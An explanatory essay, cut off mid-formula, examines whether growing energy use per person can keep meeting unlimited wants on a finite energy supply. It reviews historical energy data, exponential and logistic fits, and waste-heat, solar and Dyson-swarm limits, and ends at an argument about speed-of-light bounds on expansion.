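# Growth in energy use per person and whether unlimited wants meet finite energy in the long run

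## The argument and the concepts it uses

People use energy to grow food, heat homes, move goods and run machines, and their use per person has risen greatly over the past two centuries. World energy supply passed 600 exajoules (600 billion billion joules) in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), and demand has risen sixfold in 75 years. The old dispute over whether such growth can continue runs from the economist Thomas Malthus to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report whose computer simulations showed growth ending within a century. In *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, Abbot and Malani (2025) describe the dispute as mostly between natural scientists, who point to finite resources, and economists, who reply that better productivity and substitution can ease the constraint.

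The argument often circulates as a slogan. The economist Noah Smith (2024), in *How long can we sustain economic growth?*, quotes the broadcaster David Attenborough's version, on which anyone who believes in infinite growth in a finite environment is "either a madman or an economist". Smith thinks this a bad argument. A version precise enough to test has five steps:

1. Wants grow without limit.
2. Satisfying wants takes energy, and the energy needed per unit of satisfaction cannot fall to zero.
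3. The energy that people or their descendants could ever reach is finite.
4. So wants eventually exceed what the supply can satisfy.
5. So people, or other agents, compete for access to energy.

The physicist Tom Murphy gives the fullest published argument of this kind in *Limits to economic growth* (2022). Murphy concludes that economic growth must stop, but does not go on to argue that shortage leads to competition.

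Critics dispute different steps of the argument. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, deny that most people's wants are unlimited. Economists who stress productivity and substitution deny that energy per unit of satisfaction has a minimum high enough to matter. A few speculative physicists deny that the supply is finite. Their candidate is the background energy of empty space, which Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2024) mention in *Projections of Earth's technosphere* as a possible near-limitless source. Noah Smith, in a rebuttal to Murphy first written in 2012, grants that energy use cannot grow for ever but denies that a collision centuries away has any bearing on economics. Anyone who thinks people can share or trade a fixed supply peacefully denies that shortage leads to competition. Those who expect humanity to settle space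 dispute none of these steps, because settlement would raise the limit without removing it. The cosmic endowment, meaning all the matter and energy that Earth's descendants could use, also appears to be finite.

Step 4 follows from the three premises, but only if we read them strictly. Let W be the amount of satisfaction people want, e the energy each unit of satisfaction takes, and E the energy supply. People then need e × W of energy. If e never drops below some floor above zero, a W that grows without limit will eventually pass E divided by that floor, and people will then need more energy than E. The proof fails if the premises are slightly weaker. Wants could rise every year forever and still stay under a ceiling, as the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 keeps rising but never reaches 1. Or wants could double every few decades while the energy per unit halved over the same period, so that total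 need never grew.

Satisfaction also has no unit of measurement, so most of the literature uses economic output (GDP) in its place. The energy used per unit of satisfaction then becomes energy intensity, the energy used per unit of output. This makes the second premise testable but changes it somewhat, because GDP records what people produce and pay for, which may not track how satisfied they are.

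### Energy, power and population

A joule is a small amount of energy. In *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, his account of a dinner-table debate, Murphy reminds an economist that heating a litre of water by one degree Celsius takes 4,184 joules, whatever the technology. Power is the rate of using energy, and one watt is one joule per second. A human body runs on about 100 watts. The world's energy use of 600 exajoules a year averages about 19 terawatts (19 trillion watts), or roughly 2,300 watts for each of a little over 8 billion people.

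Total energy use is population times use per person, so when growth rates are small, the total grows at approximately the sum of the other two rates. According to Abbot and Malani, world power use grew by 2.07% a year between 1965 and 2020 and population by 1.54%, so power per person grew by only about 0.53% a year. Wants belong to individuals, but the physical limit applies to total use. A population that kept growing would therefore reach the limit even if each person's wants were modest and fully satisfied. If the population were shrinking, use per person could rise each year without increasing the total.

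Most statistics count primary energy, which is energy as taken from nature, before conversion losses. Evans and Nam (2026) explain in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* that the Energy Institute counts the energy in the fuel for coal, oil, gas and nuclear, but the electricity produced for renewables. Roughly two-thirds of primary energy turns into waste heat before it does anything useful. Losses are greater in transport, where 105 units of energy provide about 20 units of service to travellers and freight. Replacing a petrol car with an electric one charged from solar panels therefore lowers primary energy use without anyone travelling less.

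In 2025 the Institute also changed how it calculates primary energy. It stopped counting wind and solar power as the amount of fuel a power station would have burned to make the same electricity. So changes in primary energy are an imperfect guide to how much people get out of the energy they use.

### Why people can run short of something that nothing destroys

The third premise, that energy is finite, has to be about usable energy, because energy itself is conserved. After a drive, every joule from the petrol still exists, mostly as slightly warmer air, tyres and road, but the driver has used up the fuel's capacity to do work, which physicists call exergy. Under the second law of thermodynamics, every real process loses some exergy and produces entropy, a measure of disorder. *Entropy and the Limits to Growth* (Kümmel, 2024) combines the two laws in the statement that nothing happens in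 the world without energy conversion and entropy production. Engineers can get a little more work out of waste heat, at low efficiency, but they cannot turn it all back into fuel. Recycling can make a finite supply of copper last much longer, but nothing comparable is possible for energy.

Usable energy comes as a stock or as a flow. Coal and uranium are stocks, with a fixed total that people choose how fast to draw down. Sunlight is a flow, which arrives at a rate set by nature regardless of how much people have already used. In a passage quoted by Lozada (2017), Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, a founder of ecological economics, calculated the life of the Earth's stock as its size divided by average yearly depletion. He took the result as an upper bound on how long industrial society could last.

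The Sun's light is a flow of energy, and its mass is a stock. Haqq-Misra and colleagues consider hypothetical civilizations that consume a star's matter directly and so get energy faster than the star would have radiated it. But a finite stock runs out even at constant use, so if everything within reach is ultimately a stock, people can exhaust it just by continuing to want what they have now.

### The arithmetic of exponential growth

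A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same fraction each year. If present use is D₀ and the growth rate is r, use after t years is

D(t) = D₀ e^(rt).

Setting D(t) equal to 2D₀ gives the doubling time, ln 2 / r, or about 0.69 / r. Growth of 3% a year doubles use in 23 years. Doubling takes 33 years at the 2.07% that Abbot and Malani found for total power, and about 130 years at the 0.53% left for power per person.

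To find when use reaches a fixed limit L, such as the sunlight that strikes the Earth, set D(t) equal to L and solve:

t = ln(L / D₀) / r.

The time that growing energy use takes to reach a limit is inversely proportional to the growth rate, but it rises only with the logarithm of the limit. Halving the growth rate therefore doubles the time, while doubling the limit adds only one doubling time. At Murphy's convenient rate of 2.3% a year, energy use multiplies by ten each century, so a civilization starting from 19 terawatts would reach a limit of 19,000 terawatts in 300 years. If the real limit were a thousand times higher, reaching it would take another 300 years, because ln 1,000 is 6.9 and 6.9 / 0.023 is 300. At any growth rate r, a thousandfold larger limit adds 6.9 / r years.

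*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) applies the same formula to the Sun. It gives a logarithm of 9.1 for all the sunlight that reaches the Earth and 30.6 for the Sun's whole output. The second supply is about two billion times the first, but it lasts a little over three times as long.

A stock calls for a different formula, because what counts is everything used so far. If R is the size of the stock, it lasts

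t = ln(1 + rR / D₀) / r.

The largest fuel stock on Earth is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen found in seawater that fusion reactors might one day burn. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans hold 15.8 trillion exajoules of it. At the present rate of energy use, which they take as 633 exajoules a year, that would last 25 billion years, longer than the universe has existed. If energy use grew by 1% a year, it would last about 1,900 years.

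These results depend on exponential growth, which the first premise does not specify. If energy use rose each year by a fixed amount equal to 2% of today's level, it would still grow without limit, but a thousandfold increase would take about 50,000 years, compared with 345 years for exponential growth at 2%. Steps 1 to 4 can therefore all be true and establish almost nothing about when growth would reach the limit. Murphy uses his extrapolations to show that past growth rates cannot persist, and he expects energy growth to end well before it reaches the limits he calculates.

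### The Landauer limit

Some services have an obvious minimum energy requirement. Heating a litre of water by one degree Celsius takes at least 4,184 joules of heat with any technology, and electric motors are already around 90% efficient, so they have little room to improve. The second premise is harder to defend for satisfaction that consists mainly of information, such as conversation, music, thought and perhaps whole simulated lives. It is not obvious why the energy they require could not shrink towards zero.

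The physicist Rolf Landauer found a minimum for one operation on information. Erasing a bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, releases at least

kT ln 2

of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules; *Dissipative Learning* (2026) gives 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ at 300 kelvin. One joule could pay for some 350 billion billion erasures.

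Modern computers use about a billion times more energy than the Landauer limit, according to *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025). Exponential growth would eventually exhaust this room for improvement, just as it would exhaust a stock of fuel. If the number of erasures grew by 2% a year on a fixed energy budget, computers would reach the limit in about a thousand years.

It is unclear how much Landauer's principle supports the second premise. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls in proportion to temperature, so a colder computer can erase more bits per joule. More seriously, the minimum applies only to erasure, not to computing in general. As *Dissipative Learning* recounts, Charles Bennett showed that a computer can in principle work reversibly, discarding no information, in which case the limit sets no minimum energy for the computation itself. But a finite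 memory eventually fills up, and recording something new then requires erasing something old. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* also covers objections to the principle and schemes in which erasure uses angular momentum instead of energy. Deriving the second premise from Landauer's principle would mean showing that endless satisfaction requires endless erasure. That seems plausible for beings with finite memories who keep wanting new experiences, but much less so for beings content with what they have.

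### What economists mean by scarcity

Energy is already scarce in the economist's sense, so step 4 does not predict that it will become scarce in that sense. Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, defined economics as the study of human behaviour as "a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". Howson (2004), in *The Origins of Lionel Robbins's Essay on the Nature and Significance*, says this is still the most widely used definition of economics.

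Robbins sets out four conditions that must all hold for people to face a choice: they have several ends, their time and means are limited, they can put those means to different uses, and some ends matter to them more than others. Manna from heaven might have been in short supply, but if nobody could trade it or save it for later, there was no decision to make about it. Air is useful, but it is ordinarily so plentiful that nobody has to give up anything else to breathe it.

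Robbins's conditions for scarcity do not include infinite wants. Someone who wants a limited amount of bread and a limited amount of sleep, but cannot get both in a day, still faces scarcity. Robbins even allows that creatures might exist whose ends were so limited that every good was free to them. Schmidt's *The scarcity definition of economics revisited* traces how economists after Robbins replaced "alternative uses" with "unlimited human wants", whereas Claassen's *Scarcity* (2009) attributes the assumption of endless wants to Robbins himself. Robbins's text supports Schmidt's account. He does write of desires pulling people in every direction, but his reasoning works just as well if each desire is limited. Non-satiation, the economists' term for the idea that people always want more of something, is a separate assumption.

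The shortage in step 4 is therefore more than scarcity, since no increase in supply could ever cure it. This depends on the first premise, that wants are unlimited. Scarcity in Robbins's sense also doesn't imply conflict. His basic case is a man alone who has to choose how to divide his hours between work and leisure, and who has no rival. Competition requires at least a second person who wants the same energy, and some reason why the two would not trade or divide it.

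## How energy use per person has grown

An early human species, *Homo habilis*, used about 2,000 kilocalories of energy per person per day (100 watts), nearly all of it from food. North Americans around 1970 used about 230,000 kilocalories per person per day (11,000 watts). Both estimates come from the geoscientist Earl Cook, whose article *The Flow of Energy in an Industrial Society* (1971) is a common starting point for work on energy use in the distant past. Cook gave no sources for his figures. However, in *Prosperity in the Very Long Run* (2022), the historian Ian Morris reports that his own estimates for the past 16,000 years, based on archaeology, ancient texts and studies of living societies, were repeatedly close to Cook's.

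The energy historian Vaclav Smil gives lower numbers for the ancient world. In *Fossil-Fueled Civilization* he estimates that foragers used no more than 5 to 7 gigajoules a year (160 to 220 watts), Egyptians of the New Kingdom 320 to 380 watts, and people in the early Roman Empire about 570 watts. Morris's estimate for Rome is about 31,000 kilocalories a day, or 1,500 watts, more than two and a half times Smil's. It is higher partly because Morris follows the richest region of the time (here Italy) and counts building timber and other raw materials as well as food and fuel. Still, Rome is one of the best-documented ancient societies, so a disagreement this large means that estimates for the others cannot be very certain.

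They also differ on whether energy use per person rose steadily before 1800. Morris argues that it did, though with long reversals. By his account, it fell for centuries after about 100 CE, and no society regained the Roman level until Song dynasty China around 1100. He is arguing against economic historians such as Gregory Clark, who holds that the average person in 1800 was no better off than in 100,000 BC. Because Morris tracks whichever region was ahead at each date, his series could rise even if most people's use stayed the same. The European averages that Smil cites show no such rise. They fall from about 700 watts in 1500 to between 530 and 570 watts, roughly his figure for Rome, and stay in that range until 1800.

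The disagreement does not matter much for the argument about limits. Even Morris's numbers, which rise from 4,000 kilocalories per person a day in 14,000 BCE to 38,000 in 1800, work out to average growth of 0.014% a year. At that rate, energy use per person takes about 5,000 years to double.

### The world since 1800

*World energy consumption 1800-2000*, in the French reference work Encyclopédie de l'énergie, estimates that 889 million people used 305 million tonnes of oil equivalent in 1800, or 0.34 tonnes per person. A tonne of oil equivalent is 42 gigajoules, so one tonne a year is about 1,330 watts, and 0.34 tonnes a year is 460 watts. By 2000 the total had reached 9,242 million tonnes, or about 1.5 tonnes per person, which is 2,000 watts.

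Over the two centuries total use grew by 1.7% a year and population by 1.0%, which leaves about 0.7% for use per person. That average hides very uneven growth. Dividing the Encyclopédie de l'énergie's totals by populations of about 2.5 billion in 1950, 3.7 billion in 1970 and 6.1 billion in 2000 gives these yearly rates, rounded to one decimal place:

| Period | Total use | Population | Use per person | Power per person at the end |
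|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1950 | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 1,150 watts |
| 1950–1970 | 4.4% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 1,870 watts |
| 1970–2000 | 1.9% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 2,020 watts |

Almost half of the total increase in energy use per person came between 1950 and 1970. Use per person would double every 29 years at the growth rate of that period, compared with about every 270 years at the rate of the next three decades. Projections based on the postwar boom extrapolate from a short and unusual period.

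Oil supplied more than half of the extra energy in the boom, as world oil use more than quadrupled. People mostly used the new fuels in addition to the old ones. They burned nearly four times as much wood, dung and crop waste in 2000 as in 1800, although these fuels' share of the world's energy supply fell from almost all to about an eighth.

Energy use per person kept rising in some places after 1970, even though the world average nearly stalled. Asia's total use tripled between 1970 and 2000, while its population less than doubled. But populations grew fastest where people used little energy, which held the world average down. Eastern Europe's use also fell by more than a quarter in the 1990s, after the end of communism.

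### How far to trust the series

Wood and other biomass make up 298 of the 305 million tonnes in 1800, and nobody was measuring how much of it people burned. For Africa and Latin America, the compilers multiplied population by an assumed consumption per head, so the figure per person for those regions is an assumption. Many older statistics omit biomass. Excluding it, use per person grew about 170-fold between 1800 and 2000, compared with about 4.5-fold when it is included. Most of that difference comes from people switching from biomass to fuels included in those statistics.

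As with wind and solar power, statisticians can count electricity from dams and nuclear plants either directly or as the fuel needed to generate the same amount. The Encyclopédie de l'énergie counts it directly, which gives a lower value. The World Energy Council's total for 2000 is 16% higher, largely for this reason. The choice does not change the pattern of growth. Multiplying hydro and nuclear power by 2.5, roughly the ratio between the two methods, raises growth in energy use per person in 1970–2000 only from 0.26% to 0.40% a year and barely changes growth in 1950–1970.

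Measuring primary energy instead of useful energy causes a larger distortion. Smil estimates that the supply of fossil energy grew 14-fold during the twentieth century, but that the useful energy people got from it as heat, light and motion grew more than 30-fold, because stoves, engines and power stations wasted less. Per person, supply rose a little under fourfold and useful energy more than eightfold. The slowdown in primary energy after 1970 therefore overstates the slowdown in useful energy.

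### Energy use today

World energy supply grew by 1.7% in 2025, to 600 exajoules, or 2,300 watts per person, according to the Energy Institute. In *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) reports growth of 1.3%, and an average of 1.4% a year over the previous decade. Population is growing by a little under 1% a year, so energy use per person probably rose by 0.4% to 0.9% in 2025. That is faster than in 1970–2000 but far below the postwar rate.

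Some of the apparent growth from the 2,000 watts for 2000 to the 2,300 watts comes from a difference in method. The Encyclopédie counts nuclear power by the electricity it produces, while the Energy Institute counts it by the fuel it uses.

Data centres are the newest large users of electricity, and the Energy Institute's review covers them for the first time in 2026. Evans and Nam report that data centres used 788 terawatt-hours in 2025, about 2% of the world's electricity, and accounted for 15% of that year's growth in demand. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives a much lower figure for the same year, 485 terawatt-hours, or about 1.5% of electricity. The Energy Institute and the IEA presumably define data centres differently.

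Data centres' electricity use rose by 17% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* puts growth over the previous five years at about 12% a year. Data centres still account for a small share of the energy people use, averaging 7 to 11 watts of electricity per person worldwide. The IEA expects their use to roughly double by 2030.

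### The Henry Adams curve

The United States has unusually good records of energy use, and the best-known claim that use per person ought to keep rising is based on its history. J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist and futurist, makes the claim in his book *Where Is My Flying Car?* He calls the trend the Henry Adams curve, after the historian who wrote in 1907 that the power people got from the world's coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900.

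Adams was about right. Coal use grew 17-fold over those sixty years, according to the Encyclopédie de l'énergie's series. Adams thought engines also came to extract three or four times as much power from each tonne, so the power obtained from coal would have grown 50- to 70-fold, in line with the 64-fold increase that six doublings produce. But coal was largely replacing wood, and the world's total fuel use grew only two and a half times in the same period.

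Hall describes a 300-year trend of about 7% annual growth in usable energy. He attributes 3% to population growth, 2% to better efficiency and 2% to growth in energy use per person. By his account, American use per person followed the 2% curve until the 1970s, then levelled off at 10 to 12 kilowatts. If it had kept growing at 2% from 12 kilowatts in 1973, each American would now use about 34 kilowatts. Hall blames the shortfall for slower progress in transport and other energy-intensive technologies, and he wants the country to return to the curve.

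The fullest data come from *Energy Transitions in U.S. History, 1800–2019* (Suits, Matteson and Moyer, 2020), which draws on censuses, government reports, industry surveys and company accounts. Americans used 3,700 watts each in 1800 and the same in 1865. The figure rose to 7,500 watts in 1918 and 12,000 in 1973, then fell to 10,000 by 2019. Use per person roughly tripled between 1800 and 1973, an average growth rate of well under 2% a year, and almost all of the rise came after the Civil War.

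*The Gee-Whiz Energy Graph* (Schroeder, 2022) shows how Hall's chart makes the rise in energy use per person look steeper and more regular than it was. The vertical axis starts at 2 kilowatts instead of zero, which more than doubles the apparent relative increase. Hall's smooth curve is a 2%-a-year exponential shifted upward by 2.5 kilowatts, so it grows by only 0.75% a year at 4 kilowatts and 1.5% at 10. Counting every energy source, Schroeder finds average growth of 1.4% a year from 1897 to 1973, and less over any longer period.

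Hall argues that firewood should not count, and he is partly right. According to Suits and colleagues, American homes in 1815 burned about 2,800 watts of wood per person, five times the total energy use of the wealthier Dutch, in open fireplaces that left the houses frigid. Better stoves cut household use to about 900 watts by the 1930s, which appears in the statistics as people using less energy. But even with homes left out entirely, growth falls short of the 2% figure. All other uses rose from about 900 watts per person in 1800 to roughly 10,000 in 1973, or 1.4% a year.

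Similar charts have spread widely. An earlier one, from NPR's *Planet Money*, combined a cut-off axis with older data that left out some of the energy Americans used before 1949. Schroeder calculates that it made a threefold rise look eightfold. Noah Smith, the economist who rejects Murphy's argument about limits, was among those who reprinted it. Schroeder accepts that the shift in the 1970s from a long but uneven rise to a slow decline was striking, but he objects to people drawing the earlier rise as a law of steady growth.

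### Why the American rise stopped

The timing suggests that oil prices ended the rise in energy use per person. Oil-exporting countries quintupled the price between October 1973 and March 1974, and the *Planet Money* account carried by Michigan Public (2013) attributes the end of the rise to that decade's energy shock. Prices alone cannot explain why the rise never resumed, because oil became cheap again in the mid-1980s. The same account says energy efficiency kept improving for decades after the shock. People who have bought an efficient car or insulated a house do not undo the change when fuel gets cheaper. Smil thinks growth in world energy use would have slowed even without the shock, because total use had become too large to keep growing at the old rates.

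American regulation can explain at most part of the plateau in energy use per person, because other rich countries levelled off too. Hall attributes the plateau mostly to regulation, especially the rules and lawsuits that made American nuclear power expensive. Cheap nuclear electricity might well have led Americans to use more. But Western Europe also levelled off, even though France built a large nuclear industry in those years. Western Europe's total energy use rose only 11% between 1980 and 2000, according to the Encyclopédie de l'énergie, and part of that increase came from population growth.

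Industry accounts for most of the fall of about 2,000 watts in American energy use per person. It used 4,900 watts per person in 1973 and 3,200 in 2019, according to Suits and colleagues. They attribute the overall decline to more efficient equipment, the shrinking of American industry and, in the past two decades, gas power plants that waste less heat than the coal plants they replaced.

Some of the industrial drop occurred because production moved abroad. When a factory moves from Ohio to China, its energy use shifts from American statistics to Chinese ones, even if Americans keep buying the goods. The sector totals cannot separate this effect from efficiency gains in factories. Relocation cannot explain a slowdown in the world average, though, because the world total includes energy used in any country.

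The remaining explanation is saturation: people in rich countries already have about as much heating, travel and machinery as they want. Home heating fits this explanation fairly well. American homes use roughly 2,000 watts per person today, less than in 1800, and are far more comfortable. National totals fit it less well. The University of Chicago's *Energy Transitions in U.S. History* notes that Americans use around twice as much energy as British or French people of similar wealth. If people needed 10 kilowatts each to have enough, European use should have kept rising towards that level. Each country's plateau probably depends on its house sizes, distances, prices and industries.

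Prices and efficiency probably explain the turn, and the loss of heavy industry probably explains much of the later American decline. None of these explanations involves a physical limit on the supply of energy. Americans stopped using more energy per person while the country still had plenty of coal and uranium, which counts against assuming that growth continues until it reaches such a limit.

### Exponential and logistic fits

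A common alternative to exponential growth is the logistic curve, which starts out looking exponential and then levels off at a ceiling K:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))).

Here t₀ is the year in which the curve reaches half its ceiling. The yearly growth rate is r(1 − P/K), so it is close to r when use is small, half of r at the midpoint, and close to zero near the ceiling. The ceiling is therefore very hard to estimate from early data.

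Murphy uses exponential growth to calculate future limits, but he has also fitted both exponential and logistic curves to total American energy use since 1650. An exponential growing at 3% a year matches the record well until about 1980 and then overshoots badly. A logistic curve fits much better, with a midpoint in 1973 and a ceiling of 4.4 terawatts, compared with the 3 terawatts Americans were using when he made the fit. A third curve, which models a country running down a finite stock of fuel, rises to a peak in 2009 and then declines. It fits as well as the logistic curve. Murphy could not tell from the data whether the country was approaching a plateau or the start of a decline, and he warned against using either curve as a forecast.

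The logistic curve's better fit is weaker evidence than it looks. The curve has an extra parameter, its ceiling, and when the ceiling is very high the curve is practically an exponential, so it can never fit noticeably worse than one. The ceiling can also move. American use per person stayed near 4 kilowatts for most of the nineteenth century, and someone fitting a curve in 1890 could reasonably have put the ceiling there, just before use tripled. Growth could pick up again. Excluding recoveries from recessions, American energy demand grew in 2025 at its second-fastest rate this century, and the IEA attributes the growth to data centres, industry and a cold winter. Schroeder doubts that any simple formula describes the history, since a society is not a colony of bacteria in a laboratory. Still, the past half-century of American data fairly clearly rules out a pure exponential.

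### If everyone used as much as Americans

World energy use may still be far from its peak even if use per person has levelled off in rich countries, because most people use far less. If 10 billion people each used 10 kilowatts, the total would be 100 terawatts, a little over five times today's 19. At 2025's growth rate of 1.7%, the world would reach that total in about a century. Smil's figure for the richer European countries is at least 150 gigajoules per person a year, or nearly 5 kilowatts. Ten billion people at that level would use about 50 terawatts, which the world would reach in under 60 years at the same growth rate.

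The American way of life might eventually take much less than 10 kilowatts per person. An electric car, for example, needs less than a third of the energy of a petrol one, according to the Energy Institute. But new uses of energy could raise consumption. In 1971, Cook expected that the difficulty of getting rid of waste heat would limit high energy consumption in the long run.

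## How long energy use could keep growing

Cook's expectation about waste heat is based on simple physics. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and a planet surrounded by vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it. To radiate more, the planet has to get warmer, and one equation gives how much warmer it will get and how soon.

### Waste heat

Murphy sets the heat arriving at the Earth equal to the heat leaving it. Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at F = 1,360 watts per square metre, and the Earth intercepts it over a disc of area πR², where R is the planet's radius. The planet reflects a fraction α of this light, about 0.29, and absorbs the rest. People add P watts of their own. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, each square metre of a warm surface radiates σT⁴ watts, where T is the absolute temperature in kelvin and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The Earth radiates from its whole surface,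 4πR², so

F(1 − α)πR² + P = 4πR²σT⁴.

Dividing by the surface area gives 240 watts of absorbed sunlight per square metre. Today's 19 terawatts of human heat add only 0.04 watts per square metre. If P is zero, the equation gives a temperature of 255 kelvin, or −18°C. The actual average temperature is 288 kelvin because greenhouse gases trap heat, and Murphy adds 33 degrees to account for this.

For the surface to reach 373 kelvin, the boiling point of water, heat from human energy use would have to rise to about 264,000 terawatts, roughly twice the sunlight the Earth absorbs. At 2.3% growth a year from 19 terawatts, that would take ln(264,000 / 19) / 0.023, or about 415 years. Murphy calculates just over 400 years.

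A better treatment than adding a fixed 33 degrees brings the date forward by only eight years. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2025) assumes that the atmosphere keeps trapping the same fraction of the heat leaving the surface. Under that assumption, boiling takes about 220,000 terawatts.

The damage would start long before that. In *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2014) calculates when waste heat alone would warm the planet by 3°C, a rise often described as a tipping point. Radiated heat increases with the fourth power of temperature, and (291 / 288)⁴ is 1.04, so this warming would take about 4,800 terawatts of waste heat, or 4% of the heat the Sun now supplies. At 2% growth, energy use would reach that level after eight doublings, or 280 years. If population instead levels off at 9 billion and energy use eventually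 grows by 1% a year everywhere, Chaisson gets 320 years. At the 1.4% average of the past decade, it would take about 400 years.

Balbi and Lingam use two higher thresholds. One is 6°C of warming, which in some ecological models is enough to make biodiversity collapse worldwide. The other is 42°C, at which so much water vapour could enter the upper atmosphere that the planet would begin losing its oceans to space. They conclude that growth of about 1% a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years. They count from the beginning of industrial growth, around 1800, when people used less than a terawatt. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* cites the result as though the thousand years began today. Starting from today's 19 terawatts, their equation gives about 630 years to the first threshold and 840 to the second. Both estimates could be too long, because the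 equation ignores changes in the atmosphere as the planet warms.

For now, waste heat has a tiny warming effect. It adds 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with about 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added, according to Balbi and Lingam. But cutting emissions to zero would not reduce waste heat, and neither would switching from coal to fusion.

People could offset the heat they release by blocking sunlight, for instance with reflective particles in the air or shades in space, but this would gain little time. If shades blocked all the sunlight the Earth now absorbs, people could release about 122,000 terawatts without warming the planet. At 2.3% annual growth, energy use would reach that level 140 years after passing Chaisson's 4,800 terawatts, and by then the planet would be too dark for crops or solar panels.

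### Why solar power adds less heat

The calculations so far apply to energy that would otherwise have stayed in coal, uranium or deuterium. Sunlight, however, warms the Earth whether or not anyone uses it. When a panel turns light into electricity, the electricity warms a house or a computer instead of the ground beneath the panel, and the planet's total heat stays the same. A panel adds heat only if it is darker than the surface it covers, because it then absorbs light that would have been reflected into space.

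Balbi and Lingam derive a formula for this. If the Earth reflects a share A of sunlight and the panels reflect a share Aₛ, the extra heat from collecting P watts is

Q = P(A − Aₛ) / (1 − Aₛ).

If the panels are perfectly black and A = 0.3, Q is 0.3P. Fusion or coal would add all of P as heat, so solar power adds 30% as much heat for the same energy.

That formula assumes panels that turn all the light they absorb into electricity, but real panels waste most of it. Suppose a black panel with an efficiency of 20% lies on sand that reflects 30% of the light. The panel absorbs five units of light for each unit of electricity, and the sand would have reflected 1.5 of them, so each unit of electricity adds 1.5 units of extra heat. On ground as dark as the panel, it would add no extra heat. A fusion plant that turned a third of its heat into electricity would release three units of heat per unit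 of electricity, twice as much as the panel on sand.

Solar power collected on the ground also has a limit. Perfect black panels covering the whole planet would supply about 174,000 terawatts, which is all the sunlight that reaches it. The Earth would absorb the 30% of sunlight it now reflects and warm by about 27°C. Few large animals would survive that warming, but the oceans would not boil.

Collecting sunlight in space and beaming the power down loses this advantage, because the light would otherwise have missed the Earth. Chaisson points out that beaming down 4% more solar energy than the planet now receives would quickly warm it by 3°C. To avoid the heat limit, people would have to both collect and use the energy away from the Earth.

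### From the Earth's sunlight to the Sun's

On his blog, Do the Math, Murphy calculates how long solar power could meet energy demand that starts at 12 terawatts and grows 2.3% a year. Panels with 20% efficiency on all of Earth's land would supply 7,000 terawatts, enough for 275 years of growth. Perfect efficiency would add 70 years, covering the oceans another 55, and capturing the light that clouds and ice now reflect another 16. Energy use would therefore equal all the sunlight reaching Earth in about 400 years.

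Nachtrieb and Smith shorten the formula for the time to reach a limit to t = k / r, where r is the growth rate and k is the logarithm of the ratio of the limit to present energy use, which they put at 20 terawatts. The table uses their values of k and adds one for Chaisson's 3°C threshold, calculated the same way. World energy use grew by an average of 2.1% a year between 1964 and 2024.

| Limit | k | Years at 1% | Years at 2.1% | Years at 15% |
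|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3°C of warming from waste heat | 5.5 | 550 | 260 | 37 |
| All the sunlight reaching the Earth | 9.1 | 910 | 430 | 61 |
| Boiling from waste heat | 10.0 | 1,000 | 480 | 67 |
| The Sun's whole output | 30.6 | 3,060 | 1,460 | 204 |

Their boiling figure is slightly too high because it starts from 255 kelvin, the Earth's temperature without a greenhouse effect. Starting from the actual 288 kelvin, their formula gives a k of 9.3, which brings boiling forward by about 7%. The correction also puts boiling very close to the sunlight limit. Adding as much fusion power as the Earth receives from sunlight would nearly boil the planet.

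The deuterium in the oceans would not extend growth in energy use by much. At 2.1% growth a year, it would last about 950 years, but waste heat from energy use would boil the oceans in roughly half that time.

To capture the Sun's whole output, people would need a Dyson swarm, a vast fleet of collectors orbiting the Sun. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed the idea in 1960. Finding enough material would be a serious problem. Do the Math calculates that a shell 4 millimetres thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun would take as much material as the whole Earth, so the collectors would have to be far thinner or much closer to the Sun. Getting rid of heat would be less of a problem. A complete swarm at the Earth's distance would have about 550 million times the Earth's surface area to radiate from, and would settle at around 120°C if it radiated only outwards.

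No energy source on Earth could replace the swarm. Murphy notes that a planet generating as much power as the Sun would be hotter than the Sun, because it has less surface to radiate from. The Earth's surface would be about 60,000 kelvin according to the Stefan–Boltzmann law, ten times the temperature of the Sun's surface.

The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev used a similar sequence in 1964 to classify civilizations that might send signals between stars. In *How Far Can Civilization Go?* (Gray, 2021), the astronomer Robert Gray explains that Kardashev set Type I at the energy humanity commanded at the time, Type II at the output of a star and Type III at the output of a galaxy. Carl Sagan later evened out the steps and allowed decimals:

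K = log₁₀(P / 10⁶) / 10,

where P is power in watts. On Sagan's version each 0.1 is a factor of ten. Type 1 is 10,000 terawatts, and Types 2 and 3 are each ten billion times the one before. Gray puts humanity at 0.58 in 1800 and 0.72 in 2015, and 19 terawatts works out at 0.73.

The scale takes no account of heat, though it makes the next step look like a natural stage of development. A civilization that reached Type 1 with fusion plants on an Earth-like planet would warm it by nearly 6°C, about Balbi and Lingam's lower threshold. To go far beyond Type 1, a civilization has to expand into space.

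### The speed of light

At Murphy's 2.3% growth rate, energy use would reach the output of all 100 billion stars in the Milky Way about 1,100 years after it reached the Sun's. At Gray's 1%, it would reach Type 3 in 5,000 years. Neither is possible, as both point out, since light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy.

The speed of light does more than delay these dates, because it rules out lasting exponential growth altogether. Suppose settlers spread out in every direction at a constant speed v through space that contains n stars per cubic light year. After t years they have reached

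N(t) = (4/3)πn(vt)³

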